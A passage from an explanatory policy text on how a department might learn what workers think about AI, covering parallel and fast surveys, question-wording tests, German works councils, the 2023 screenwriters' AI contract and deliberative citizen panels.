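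The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans the same kind of comparison before it lets people answer the Current Population Survey online. It wants to run a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a jump in reported unemployment came from the economy or the new format. The whole plan would take three years and cost about $60 million a year.

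A sensible answer to the objection is for the department to run a fast survey before its decision and repeat a few official questions in it. When the slower official results arrive, it can see how far its own sample was off and correct later waves. This works only if the official surveys continue, and some have no explicit basis in law. Senator Mark Kelly's *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would authorize three of them and require that businesses be asked about AI every quarter for ten years.

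If money is short, the official should cut questions before cutting the sample. The official can also test wordings on a cheaper opt-in panel and save the probability sample for the final version. Randomly splitting the panel between two wordings still allows a fair comparison. Careless respondents may make a real difference harder to detect, so a test that finds none is weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

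### Other ways to hear workers

Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, can negotiate what a notice about AI systems should say. In Germany, an employer that wants to install technology that can monitor staff needs the works council's agreement or, if the two can't agree, a ruling from a conciliation board. The council can ask how the software works and propose changes. But many workplaces have no council, and job seekers can't vote in council elections.

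Union bargaining can also produce a detailed settlement. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the contract that followed, studios could not require writers to use AI and had to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. Ninety-nine percent of the members who voted approved the contract. A poll might have shown that nearly all writers wanted protection, but not that they would give up five months of work to get it or accept these terms. However, other people also lost work during the strike and had no vote on the deal.

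A deliberative panel brings together a random group of perhaps 100 people, pays them for their time, and has them question experts and opponents before they make recommendations. This suits questions that most people have never considered, such as which scoring systems are important enough to require notice. With 100 people, its percentages have a margin of error of about ten points. Members also know far more by the end than other workers do, so their conclusions show what workers might want if they were informed, rather than what they want now.

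The department could recruit such a panel from its own survey respondents. It would already have their answers, so it could see whether people who agreed to attend differed from those who declined, and which opinions changed during the discussion. It could then ask the rest of the sample about the panel's proposals in the next round of interviews.
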